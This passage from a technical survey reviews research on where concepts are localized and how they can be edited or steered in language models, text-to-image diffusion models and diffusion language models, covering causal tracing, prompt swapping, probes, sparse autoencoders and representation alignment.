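Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced this form of causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and applied it to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention layers up to 1.6.

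"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to conclude that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject. The paper tested this by changing the weights of a single such layer so that the model would, for example, place the Space Needle in Paris. The method, called ROME, worked very well, so tracing seemed to have shown where to edit.

Hase and colleagues then checked whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. They took 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

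Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

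They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. This would explain why edits at layers 4 to 9 work even for facts that tracing places at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Those facts also show that the "middle layers" result holds only on average. So the layer where tracing finds a concept may not be the best one to steer, and a successful edit doesn't prove that the layer held the concept before the edit.

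### Tracing in Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 168 captions for objects, 560 for styles, 560 for colours and 56 for actions, such as "a tiger running". They added noise to the word that named the attribute and restored one of the U-Net's 70 layers at every denoising step. They counted a layer as causal if restoring it produced images that matched the original captions well enough.

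Many layers in the U-Net passed the test, most of them in its second half. Which layers passed depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, colour or action, while the central cross-attention layer could restore only actions. Most cross-attention layers failed, although the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

Of the text encoder's 24 layers, by contrast, only the first self-attention layer could restore the image for all four attributes, and only at the last token of the word or phrase for the attribute. The encoder is a CLIP model that processes text from left to right, as GPT does, but it wasn't trained to predict the next word. Its causal site is in attention at the start of the network, whereas Meng and colleagues found GPT's in middle feed-forward layers. The causal site was also in the first self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion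 2.1, whose CLIP encoder has 46 layers.

Basu and colleagues tested the site by changing one weight matrix in a self-attention layer so that the encoder treated "Van Gogh" like a neutral phrase. The edit worked at the first layer and failed at the other 11. Unlike in GPT-J, tracing predicted where editing would work. An edit that removed 50 artists at once lowered the average similarity between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21.

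But the edited model could still draw a concept when the prompt didn't name it. After the researchers removed Van Gogh, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced his style. After they mapped the Eiffel Tower to the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the tower. The site in the encoder seems to link a name to a concept, while the U-Net keeps the ability to draw it.

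The finding that knowledge is "distributed" in the U-Net is less certain, for two reasons. First, the threshold for counting a layer as causal was lenient. People judged which layers restored the images for ten prompts per attribute, and the researchers set the threshold at the lowest average score among the layers that passed. Second, and more seriously, a restored activation may contain part of the picture. If an apple is already forming in the clean run, copying the activation gives the corrupted run a rough apple at every step, whether or not that layer stores anything about apples. Consistent with this, some layers could still restore the object when noise replaced the whole caption in all later cross-attention layers. A better test would restore a layer only during the first few steps, before an apple has formed in the clean run.

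### Where tracing failed and what replaced it

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found in a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, that tracing gave different results in newer models. In SDXL, only about 5% of the U-Net's layers were causal, and in DeepFloyd, which also has a U-Net, none was strongly causal. Neither model had a single causal site in its text encoder.

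SDXL has two CLIP encoders and DeepFloyd uses T5, so Basu and colleagues conclude that the single site appears only when one CLIP encoder is the model's only text encoder. With two encoders, restoring a layer in one leaves the other corrupted. If the U-Net depends on both, tracing will find no such site, as in the second row of the earlier table.

LocoGen replaces tracing with a form of prompt swapping. It gives a different prompt to a window of m adjacent cross-attention layers and the original prompt to the rest, tries every position for the window, and keeps the one that changes the attribute most. For a style or object, the new prompt is neutral, and the best window lowers the image's CLIP similarity to the original prompt the most. For a fact such as who the British monarch is, the new prompt names a different person, and the best window makes the image most similar to the new prompt.

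| Model | Text encoder | Cross-attention layers | Layers swapped | Objects: first layer | Style: first layer | Facts: first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | 16 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | CLIP | 16 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Larger CLIP | 16 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | 70 | 3 to 5 | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | 22 | 3 | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

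In DeepFloyd, the window of layers that carries Van Gogh's style starts at layer 12, and the one for Monet's starts at layer 16. The model's depiction of the British monarch depends on layer 6, and its depiction of the US president depends on layer 12.

The SDXL result is consistent with evidence from a different method, sparse autoencoders. Surkov and colleagues used them to link the blocks down.2.1 and up.0.1, which contain layers 15 and 45, to composition and style.

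Cross-attention therefore looks unimportant in tracing but decisive in swapping. Both results can be right, because a single clean cross-attention layer is rarely enough to restore a style when the prompt is corrupted everywhere else. But when two crucial layers lack the style, the other layers may not make up for it.

In a human study, five people compared 132 pairs of images, each with and without the swap. The paper counts every rating above the lowest on a five-point scale as confirming the effect, which gives 92.6%. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 87% of ratings for facts, 62% for objects and only 38% for styles. The chosen layers thus control most of what the raters saw for facts, but much of an artist's style often survives the swap.

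Basu and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that carry an artist's style within the chosen layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They ranked the neurons by how much their values differed between prompts with and without the artist's name, then switched off the top 50 or 100 of 1,280. This weakened the style. Switching off more neurons weakened it further but also damaged the images. The neurons probably also help represent other concepts, as superposition would predict.

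### Attention contribution in diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, extended the search to PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. Trying every window is slow in large models, so they first rank the blocks by how much the words for a concept change the image patches. The contribution of text token j to image patch i in one block is

cont_ij = ‖ Σ_h attn_ij^h · v_j^h · W_o^h ‖

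Here h indexes the block's attention heads, which run in parallel. attn_ij^h is the weight that patch i gives to token j in head h, v_j^h is the token's value vector in that head, and W_o^h is the matrix that turns the head's result into a change to the patch. The formula sums these changes over the heads and takes the length of the result.

A token's contribution to a patch can differ greatly from its attention weights. Suppose one head gives a token a weight of 0.6 and would add (1, 0) to the patch at full weight, while another gives it a weight of 0.2 and would add (−3, 0). The weighted changes are (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), which cancel, so the token contributes nothing to the patch even though both heads attend to it.

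The full procedure has four steps:

1. Write prompts that contain the concept, such as "the Batman walking through a desert", and generate images from several starting noises.
2. In each block, average the contribution of the concept's tokens over all patches, prompts and starting noises.
3. Select the K blocks with the highest averages.
4. Give those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", and check whether the concept disappears. This step uses new prompts.

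The concepts come from six categories: 1,108 artistic styles, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 kinds of sensitive content, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks and 40 animals. The researchers used CLIP and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether the concept was still there. For styles, they used CSD, a measure of stylistic similarity.

Zarei and colleagues report that knowledge is highly concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more diffuse in PixArt-α. They took the top 40% of blocks for each concept and counted how often each block appeared, which measures whether different concepts share the same blocks. If each artist's style depended on a single but different block, the counts would look diffuse even though every style was perfectly localized.

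Swapping prompts in progressively more blocks better measures how concentrated a concept is. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, swapping the top four removed the recognizable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12. So most styles in PixArt-α are fairly localized, though they don't all depend on the same blocks.

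The simple styles of Patrick Caulfield and James Turrell needed very few blocks, while the textured styles of Monet and Van Gogh needed many. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the groups of artists, it also linked more detailed styles to more blocks. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence, since a language model can find a plausible theme in many lists of artists. The number of blocks could also depend on how often an artist appears in the training data.

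In FLUX, withholding a concept from the top blocks removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities more effectively than animals. Withholding it from two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for characters. Zarei and colleagues infer that knowledge about animals is more widely distributed. It may also be more redundant. If any of several blocks can supply enough information to draw a panther, the model will keep drawing one until the concept is withheld from nearly all of them.

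### How reliable is the ranking?

Zarei and colleagues checked their ranking against a search through all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first. Swapping the best window lowered the style score by 0.081, while swapping the six top-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.070. The ranking is much faster than the search and gets 86% of the effect, but it did worse than the best window even though it wasn't limited to adjacent blocks. A large contribution is therefore a good but imperfect guide to how much a block matters.

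The score also counts only the tokens that name the concept, such as "panther", so it can miss information that moves to other tokens. T5 lets every token attend to every other, and Basu and colleagues (2024) attribute the failure of their weight edits on DeepFloyd to this, since tokens after the artist's name also carry the style. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a more extreme case in models with joint attention. Some text encoders wrap each prompt in a fixed chat template. The template's tokens contain little about the prompt when they enter the image generator, but inside it they come to hold the object's identity. Early blocks determine the identity, middle blocks carry it forward and late blocks refine the picture.

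A concept confined to one block can still be spread over many patches, as with the states that *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* traced to block 18 of FLUX.1.

Zarei and colleagues also used the ranking to choose which blocks to retrain. Retraining five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed artists' styles about as well as retraining the whole model, did less damage to other concepts and used about 30% less memory. But they compared this only with retraining the whole model. Given the results of Hase and colleagues, a comparison with retraining five other blocks is more important, because without it we can't tell whether the gain came from choosing the right blocks or just from changing fewer weights.

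### Choices that the prompt leaves open

Prompt swapping can only locate concepts that the prompt mentions. A prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, but the picture usually shows one. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, looked for the layers that determine such unspecified attributes.

Researchers generated many images from the same open prompt, labelled them with a classifier, and trained linear probes to predict each label from the activations at every layer and step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes for gender were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and most accurate near the centre of the U-Net. This makes sense because the prompt doesn't specify gender, so the choice must come from the starting noise. Self-attention can combine hints from different parts of the image, such as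 the hair and the lips, into a consistent person.

Zaleska and colleagues then steered the same blocks after either self-attention or cross-attention, using the probes' weights as fixed vectors. They aimed for equal shares of each gender, age group or race. The scores below measure the distance from the target shares, so lower is better:

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
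| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |
| Retraining cross-attention | 0.535 | 0.681 | 0.449 |
| Retraining self-attention | 0.463 | 0.770 | 0.524 |

For gender, 0.564 corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10. Steering after cross-attention improves this to about 76 to 24, and steering after self-attention to about 56 to 44. Self-attention is therefore the better place to steer these attributes. When the researchers retrained the layers instead, self-attention gave better results than cross-attention for gender but worse results for age and race.

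The clearest test of layer selection used SDXL and the prompt "a photo of the USA president". Zaleska and colleagues tried to steer 100 images towards Barack Obama:

| Layers steered | Images changed to Obama | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Probe accuracy helps to find good layers here, since the selected layers did much better than random ones. But steering random layers still changed half the images, so steering can work without using exactly the selected 20. The random layers also changed the pictures less overall, and steering them more strongly might have closed some of the gap. For SANA, the paper shows only example images. In these, steering six of the 20 self-attention layers changed the background less than steering all of them.

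Zaleska and colleagues argue that the model makes these open choices by a different mechanism from the one it uses to follow explicit prompts. On new images, linear probes distinguished activations for "a photo of a man" from those for men who appeared without being requested with 62% accuracy. For younger people, accuracy was 89%. But the activations should differ even if the mechanism were the same, because the prompts differ. Steering vectors from explicit prompts also balanced gender about as well as those from open prompts (0.087 against 0.089), so the two cases seem to share a usable direction.

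### How much depends on architecture?

The effect of swapping the text in one block depends on the model's architecture. In PixArt-α and SANA, which use cross-attention as Stable Diffusion does, the experimenter can withhold a concept from one block without changing the text that other blocks receive. In FLUX, which uses joint attention, the swap also changes the text that later blocks receive unless the experimenter restores the original. This carryover could make concepts in FLUX look concentrated in fewer blocks than they are.

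It is much harder to say whether the architecture determines where concepts end up. Basu and colleagues (2024) point out that OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from the image generator Midjourney, has the same control layers as the original. They take this as a sign that architecture matters more than training data. But fine-tuning starts from a trained model and may not change which layers control which concepts. A fairer test would train the same architecture from scratch on different data.

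The text encoder may also affect which layers control a concept. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 have similar U-Nets and amounts of training data but different CLIP encoders, and the layers that control objects and facts differ between them. DeepFloyd also has a U-Net, but which of its layers control a concept depends on the prompt, so a U-Net doesn't guarantee a fixed location for each kind of concept.

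The same problem affects the comparison between transformers. SANA encodes prompts with a small language model, PixArt-α uses T5, and the two had different training data. Their sizes are also hard to compare, because Zarei and colleagues count 10 blocks in SANA while Zaleska and colleagues count 20. The concentration in SANA could come from any of these differences.

Someone steering a model should therefore not copy layer numbers from another model, even if both are U-Nets or both are transformers. Prompt swapping can suggest candidate layers for concepts named in the prompt, and probes can suggest them for other concepts. The final choice should come from comparing the effects of steering the candidate layers and an equal number of random layers, each at its best strength.

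## Separating the effects of architecture, training objective and data

If a concept is a direction in a language model but not in an image generator, the cause could be the architecture, training objective, data or text encoder, because the two models differ in all of these. Models that share some of these features with each can help narrow down the cause. Suppose a next-token language model scores 90 on a test of linearity and an image diffusion model scores 70. If a diffusion language model scored 88, most of the gap would come from the change from text to images, whereas a score of 72 would suggest that the training objective was responsible.

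Real pairs of models rarely differ in only one respect:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net and diffusion transformer | Task and, broadly, the loss | Data, size, text encoder |
| Next-token and diffusion language model | Text, softmax over a vocabulary | Direction of attention, data, starting weights |
| Image models with and without text input | Task, loss, sometimes architecture | Data, size |
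| Transformers on text and on images | Attention, residual stream | Data, loss, form of the input |

### What image models alone can show

U-Nets and diffusion transformers can both serve as the denoiser in a diffusion model, but most published pairs also differ in data, size and text encoder, so it is hard to explain why they store an artist's style in different places. An and colleagues removed much of this problem by matching the number of training images and the amount of computation, and still found very different Jacobians. The Jacobians of U-Nets and transformers generally have similarly low rank, however, so architecture may have more effect on which directions matter than on how many do. In toy recurrent networks, architecture even determined whether the representation was linear.

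Transformers trained on images have a residual stream, as those trained on text do, but their data and usually their loss are different. The models that Ding probed for viewing angle include two that don't process text. MAE learns to fill in missing patches of photographs, with a squared-error loss, and DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion transformer that takes a class label instead of a prompt. Linear probes on their activations were off by only 2.1° for MAE and 4.4° for DiT-XL/2. A transformer can therefore make a quantity linearly readable without words or a softmax over a vocabulary, though these probes don't show that moving the activations along one direction would change that quantity.

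### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks. Each training step hides a random share t of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of each correct token, summed over the hidden tokens and multiplied by 1/t. To generate text, the model starts with only blanks, predicts every token at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats the process for the remaining blanks.

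These models still use a softmax over a vocabulary, so the theory that derives directions from softmax applies to their last layer too. Comparing them with next-token models can show whether directions depend on predicting text from left to right, but not whether they depend on softmax.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion language models and compared each with a next-token model of similar size. They paired Dream-7B with Qwen-2.5-7B, and LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B.

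Comparing Dream with Qwen gives limited evidence about the effect of the training objective, because Dream started from Qwen's weights. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between each token's activations in consecutive layers. In LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, the cosines stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 of 32 layers. Dream had no such plateau, and its cosines closely followed Qwen's. LLaDA kept 94% of its score on grade-school mathematics problems when six of its layers were skipped, while Qwen kept only 42% when four of its 28 layers were skipped. Any linear directions found in Dream may therefore come from Qwen's next-token training. LLaDA avoids this problem, but it differs from LLaMA in training data as well as objective.

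### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion language models

Wang, Jiang and colleagues placed their autoencoders in the residual stream at six layers of each model. They gave each autoencoder about 16,000 features and trained it on the same public text collection. For diffusion language models, they also had to choose which positions to train on, so they trained one autoencoder on masked positions and another on visible ones.

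The reconstruction score divides the squared error by the average squared length of the activations rather than by their variance, so an autoencoder can raise its score just by reproducing the average activation. If the average made up 80% of the squared length, an autoencoder could score 0.8 without using any features.

A more informative test replaces the activation with its reconstruction, runs the rest of the network and measures the change in the loss. This usually makes a next-token model's predictions worse, but in the early layers of the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA, reconstructions with few active features made predictions better. The reconstruction is computed from the activation alone, so it can't add information about the text, but it may remove variation that interferes with the later layers. The effect does not require the early layers to be similar to one another, as they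 are in LLaDA, because Dream shows it without that similarity.

To find out what the features represent, Wang, Jiang and colleagues had a language model describe the tokens that most activated each one. A second model then used the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The researchers conclude that the features are interpretable, as they are in ordinary language models.

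### Does steering work better in diffusion language models?

The researchers also steered with single features. In the diffusion models, they added the feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, at all positions in Dream and only at masked positions in LLaDA. The overall score is the gain in the concept plus 0.3 times the fractional drop in perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is to predict. The table uses the Dream autoencoder trained on masked positions:

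| Layer | 1 | 5 | 10 | 14 | 23 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept gain, Qwen | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Concept gain, Dream | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Overall score, Qwen | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Overall score, Dream | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Up to layer 10, steering changed the concept slightly more in Qwen, but Dream scored higher overall because its output was more fluent. Qwen scored higher overall at layer 14. Steering changed the concept more in Dream only in the last two layers, mainly at layer 27, where features hardly worked in Qwen.

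In the other pair, steering at the first layer raised the perplexity of LLaMA's text about ninefold, giving it an overall score of −2.29, while LLaDA scored 0.13. At the fifth of the six layers, LLaMA scored 0.04 and the two LLaDA autoencoders scored 0.17 and 0.20. The paper describes LLaDA's advantage in deep layers as typically two- to tenfold, but ratios mean little for a score that can be zero or negative.

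Both kinds of model were steered over the same range of strengths, but the amount of steering wasn't matched, because Dream received the vector at every position in all 30 steps. Activations don't carry over between steps, so the additions don't simply accumulate, but each token in Dream attends to a sequence that the vector has altered on both sides of it. A fairer test would compare the models at strengths that reduce their fluency equally. It would also check for repetition, because repetitive text has low perplexity, and steering at layer 27 with the autoencoder trained on visible positions lowered Dream's perplexity by 18%.

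These results show that feature directions can steer both kinds of language model. They are weaker evidence that diffusion training makes directions more effective.

### Features and the order of decoding

A diffusion language model can fill in its blanks in any order, but the order affects its accuracy. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested Dream on 800 grade-school mathematics problems, having it fix one token at each of 128 steps. Dream solved 8% of the problems when it fixed tokens in random order. It solved 56% when it started with the tokens that had the largest gap in probability between its two best guesses, and 59% when it started with those whose probabilities were least spread out.

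At each step, the researchers listed the strongest features at every position and compared each list with the one from the previous step. They measured similarity by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If features 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 3 and 4, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5.

When tokens were decoded in random order, the features changed little from step to step. In the two confidence-based orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled. Features in deep layers kept changing even after the token was fixed. The researchers suggest that such patterns could help in designing decoding orders. However, they compared only three orders, two of them similar, so the patterns might reflect the difference between text that solves the problem and text that doesn't.

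The study also tested whether features survive further training. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at layer 27. Instruction tuning therefore changed the features most at this layer, the deepest, which is also where steering worked best.

### Other ways to probe and steer them

The sampler can also change how well steering seems to work. Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*, choose which predicted token to fix next by its score

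r = λ · confidence + (1 − λ) · contribution

The contribution measures how much the target, such as negative sentiment, would weaken without that token, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose one token has a confidence of 0.9 and a contribution of 0.2, and another has a confidence of 0.8 and a contribution of 0.9. The first token ranks higher on confidence alone, but with λ = 0.75 the second scores higher, at 0.825 compared with 0.725.

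In LLaDA, giving the contribution more weight strengthened the target and made the text less fluent, whether the model was unsteered or steered with a difference of means or Activation Transport. The same happened for sentiment in Dream. Two studies could therefore use the same steering vector and get different results because their samplers differ. Aigueperse and colleagues kept each steering method at one strength, so their experiment doesn't test whether the effect is proportional to steering strength.

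The timing of steering also matters in text diffusion models, as it does in image generators. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found that different attributes of a text settle at different denoising steps, so it varies the strength of its feature steering to match.

A small probing experiment gives a less favourable picture of linearity. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tried to detect major translation errors from LLaDA's activations at masked positions. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a passage with an error above one without, so guessing gives 0.5:

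| Share of tokens masked | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.659 | 0.737 |
| 90% | 0.523 | 0.568 |

The linear probe for translation errors missed information that the non-linear probe found, whereas in Ghorbani's movement models the two kinds of probe were almost equally good at detecting balance. But there are many kinds of translation error, so a single direction for all of them would be surprising in any model.

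### Denoising vectors instead of filling in blanks

Continuous diffusion language models are more similar to image generators because they remove Gaussian noise from vectors. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, studied one called ELF. A frozen T5 encoder turns text into vectors, and ELF learns to recover those vectors from noisy versions. At the end of generation, the whole network runs once more to turn the finished vectors into tokens.

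Du and Ma replaced that last run with a linear map plus an offset, applied to each vector separately. The map chose the same token as the full decoder 97.2% of the time, and 95.7% of the time in AURORA, an independently trained model. Numbers and rare words made up a disproportionate share of the disagreements, and perplexity rose from 24.7 to about 26.3. The full decoder also uses context that the linear map ignores. When the researchers kept eight vectors fixed and altered the surrounding ones, the decoder changed 1.1 to 2.4% of its choices for those eight.

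A denoiser's output can be almost entirely readable with a linear map. But ELF learned to reproduce T5's vectors, so this linearity may come from T5 rather than from learning to denoise.

### Inheriting directions from the text encoder

Text-to-image models have the same problem. Suppose the encoder's vector for "face" changes from e to e + v when the prompt asks for a smile. Cross-attention multiplies prompt vectors by a matrix W to get the values that it adds to the image:

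W · (e + v) = W · e + W · v

If the attention weights stay the same, a smile adds the fixed vector W · v, scaled by those weights, whatever else is in the picture. Here v is the encoder's direction for smiling, and W is the matrix that transforms it. A researcher who finds a smile direction in the denoiser may therefore have found only a transformed copy of the encoder's.

Image models without text input are the best control for the effect of language. The smile, age and pose directions in h-space came from such models, and Haas and colleagues found some of them without using CLIP, so a denoiser can learn usable directions without language. This evidence comes mostly from U-Nets and aligned faces, so it doesn't show how much of the linearity in FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3 comes from the text encoder.

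In *The Universal Normal Embedding*, Tasker, Betser and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without text input. They used DDIM inversion to turn 19,867 celebrity photographs into starting noise, then trained linear classifiers to predict 40 attributes from that noise. They gave the Stable Diffusion models an empty prompt, so these models received no description of the picture during inversion. The classifiers did only slightly worse than those trained on embeddings from CLIP and other image encoders, and much better than those trained on pixels.

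The noise from a model without text input was clearly harder to read, but that model was also smaller and was trained only on celebrity faces. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on celebrity faces made its noise harder to read too, so narrow training data may explain part of the difference. Pixels are also an easy baseline for Stable Diffusion to beat, because its inversion starts from the compressed image, which may already be easier to read than pixels.

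A direct test would be to train two copies of a text-to-image model on the same captioned images, one with T5 as its text encoder and the other with an arbitrary fixed vector for each word. If directions for "smiling" or "old" worked equally well in both denoisers, the encoder's geometry would not explain them.

### ELROND

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, look for directions in the encoded prompt itself. They start with 10,000 images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a cat", and repeat these steps for many pairs of images:

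1. Add noise to one image and let the denoiser estimate the clean version.
2. Compute the squared difference between that estimate and the other image.
3. Find the gradient with respect to the vector for "cat", which shows how to change the word's vector to bring the estimate closer to the other image.

Principal components or a sparse autoencoder then reduce the gradients to a smaller set of directions. Adding one of these directions to the vector for "cat" changed SDXL's pictures about three times as much as adding a random vector of the same length. Across five concepts, the average visual distance was 0.22 to 0.29 for the discovered directions and 0.07 to 0.10 for random ones. The method also found recognizable directions in FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer.

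To check the method against a known answer, the researchers trained a small U-Net to draw coloured shapes. Its input was a list of numbers for shape, colour, size and position, which a linear map turned into a 64-number vector. The recovered subspaces contained 94 to 97% of the true ones. However, the linear map gave each attribute a direction by design, so the experiment doesn't test whether a denoiser would create directions itself.

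### Straight in one space and crooked in another

Skierś and colleagues also moved SDXL's prompt vectors in a straight line between two concepts, for example from "Person" to "Old person", and kept the starting noise fixed. They then used CLIP to turn the resulting images back into vectors. The table compares the averages over 700 such paths with a semicircle cut into ten equal steps:

| Measure | Straight line | Semicircle | Paths in CLIP space |
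|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between consecutive steps | 1 | 0.95 | −0.47 |
| Distance between the ends divided by path length | 1 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

The researchers describe the paths as strongly curved, but the negative cosine suggests they are more jagged than a smooth curve. If each image's vector varied at random around a fixed point, the average cosine would be −0.5, because a step one way tends to be followed by a step back. The ratio over six steps would be 0.17. Part of the measured crookedness could therefore come from small details that change between images and affect CLIP's vectors.

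A path can be straight in one space and not in another. For example, a point that moves steadily around a circle follows a straight line if we plot its angle against time, but not if we plot its two coordinates. ELROND's straight path is in the text encoder's output and its crooked path is in CLIP's image space, so neither shows the shape of the path inside the denoiser. This also complicates using CLIP to score steering, because equal changes in the generator can produce unequal changes in CLIP.

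### Linear maps between independently trained models

"Universal" can also mean that different networks learn the same features. One test is model stitching, which *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2014. The experimenter runs the first part of one network, converts its activations with a simple learned map, and feeds them into the last part of another. If the combination works well, the second network can use what the first one computed. Another approach describes each input by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs. Rotating all the activations leaves these similarities unchanged, so the descriptions remain comparable between networks whose activations differ by a rotation.

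Tasker and colleagues cite studies that found linear maps between different kinds of image generator, including diffusion models. They extended this work to encoders by fitting linear maps from the starting noise of Stable Diffusion to the vectors of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINOv3. The average cosine similarity between converted and true vectors was about 0.8 for CLIP and 0.55 for DINOv3. When they applied classifiers trained on each encoder to the converted noise, accuracy fell by at most 0.23 percentage points.

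The noise has 16,384 numbers per image and there were only 15,893 training images, so if the activations are linearly independent, a linear map could fit the training pairs perfectly even if the two spaces were unrelated. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that when linearly independent activations have at least as many numbers as there are inputs, a similarity measure that allows any invertible linear map can't distinguish between two models. Tasker and colleagues dealt with this problem by scoring their maps on 3,974 other images.

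A second concern about the high cosines is that all the images are faces. Their CLIP vectors may be so similar that always predicting the average vector would also give a high cosine. Accuracy can also mislead, because if 5% of people wear hats, a classifier that never predicts hats is right 95% of the time. Refitting the maps after shuffling the pairings between noise and photographs would show how much of the match comes from averages.

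### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that networks become more alike as they improve, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Their main evidence is the overlap between nearest neighbours in image and language models. For each photograph and its caption, they find the ten nearest photographs in an image model and the ten nearest captions in a language model. If six of the ten belong to the same pairs, the overlap is 0.6. With 1,000 pairs, random neighbours would give about 0.01.

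Whether the trend appears depends on the measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) reports that, after controlling for network width and depth, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) no longer found the trend in some measures that compare all distances at once. The latter paper concludes that networks share local neighbourhoods but not global geometry. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the apparent agreement may reflect spurious correlations.

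Bangachev and colleagues try to explain the agreement with the linear representation hypothesis. They write the activation for an input X as

f(X) = A · (Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z lists which attributes X has, with a 1 or a 0 for each, and is the same for every model. M gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies M and Z entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions. M, A and the noise differ between models. Inputs that share many attributes will then be neighbours in every good model, even if larger distances differ between models.

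The researchers tested this on 30 sets of representations from text encoders, image encoders, models trained on both, and language models. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each set and compared the neighbourhood overlap before and after:

- **Sparse features usually agreed more than the original activations**, especially between text and image models. Most of the exceptions were pairs that handle the same kind of data. MAE, whose activations agreed unusually poorly with other models, agreed much better after the conversion.
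- **Individual features matched.** The researchers paired the features of two models one to one to maximize their correlation, then repeated this after shuffling the inputs. The real correlations were higher by thousands of standard deviations.
- **Subtracting each model's average activation helped** for every pair of models.
- **Frequent words agreed more than rare ones** between language models and text encoders. This held when the researchers used only words that are a single token, or only one part of speech.

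The shuffling rules out a chance match, but the match could still be weak, because even a small correlation can be thousands of standard deviations from zero in a large sample. The word-frequency result fits Merullo and colleagues' evidence that language models represent frequent facts more linearly.

These experiments are better evidence that models share features than that models represent attributes as directions. The formula is built on the assumption that attributes are directions. An autoencoder can cover a curve, such as the circle discussed earlier, with many narrow features. If two models represent the time of day on a circle, an autoencoder trained on each could learn one feature for early morning and another for noon. These features would match one to one across the models, although neither model has a single direction for time. The study also includes no image generators, and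 its largest model has 4 billion parameters.

### Why a linear map doesn't prove that concepts are directions

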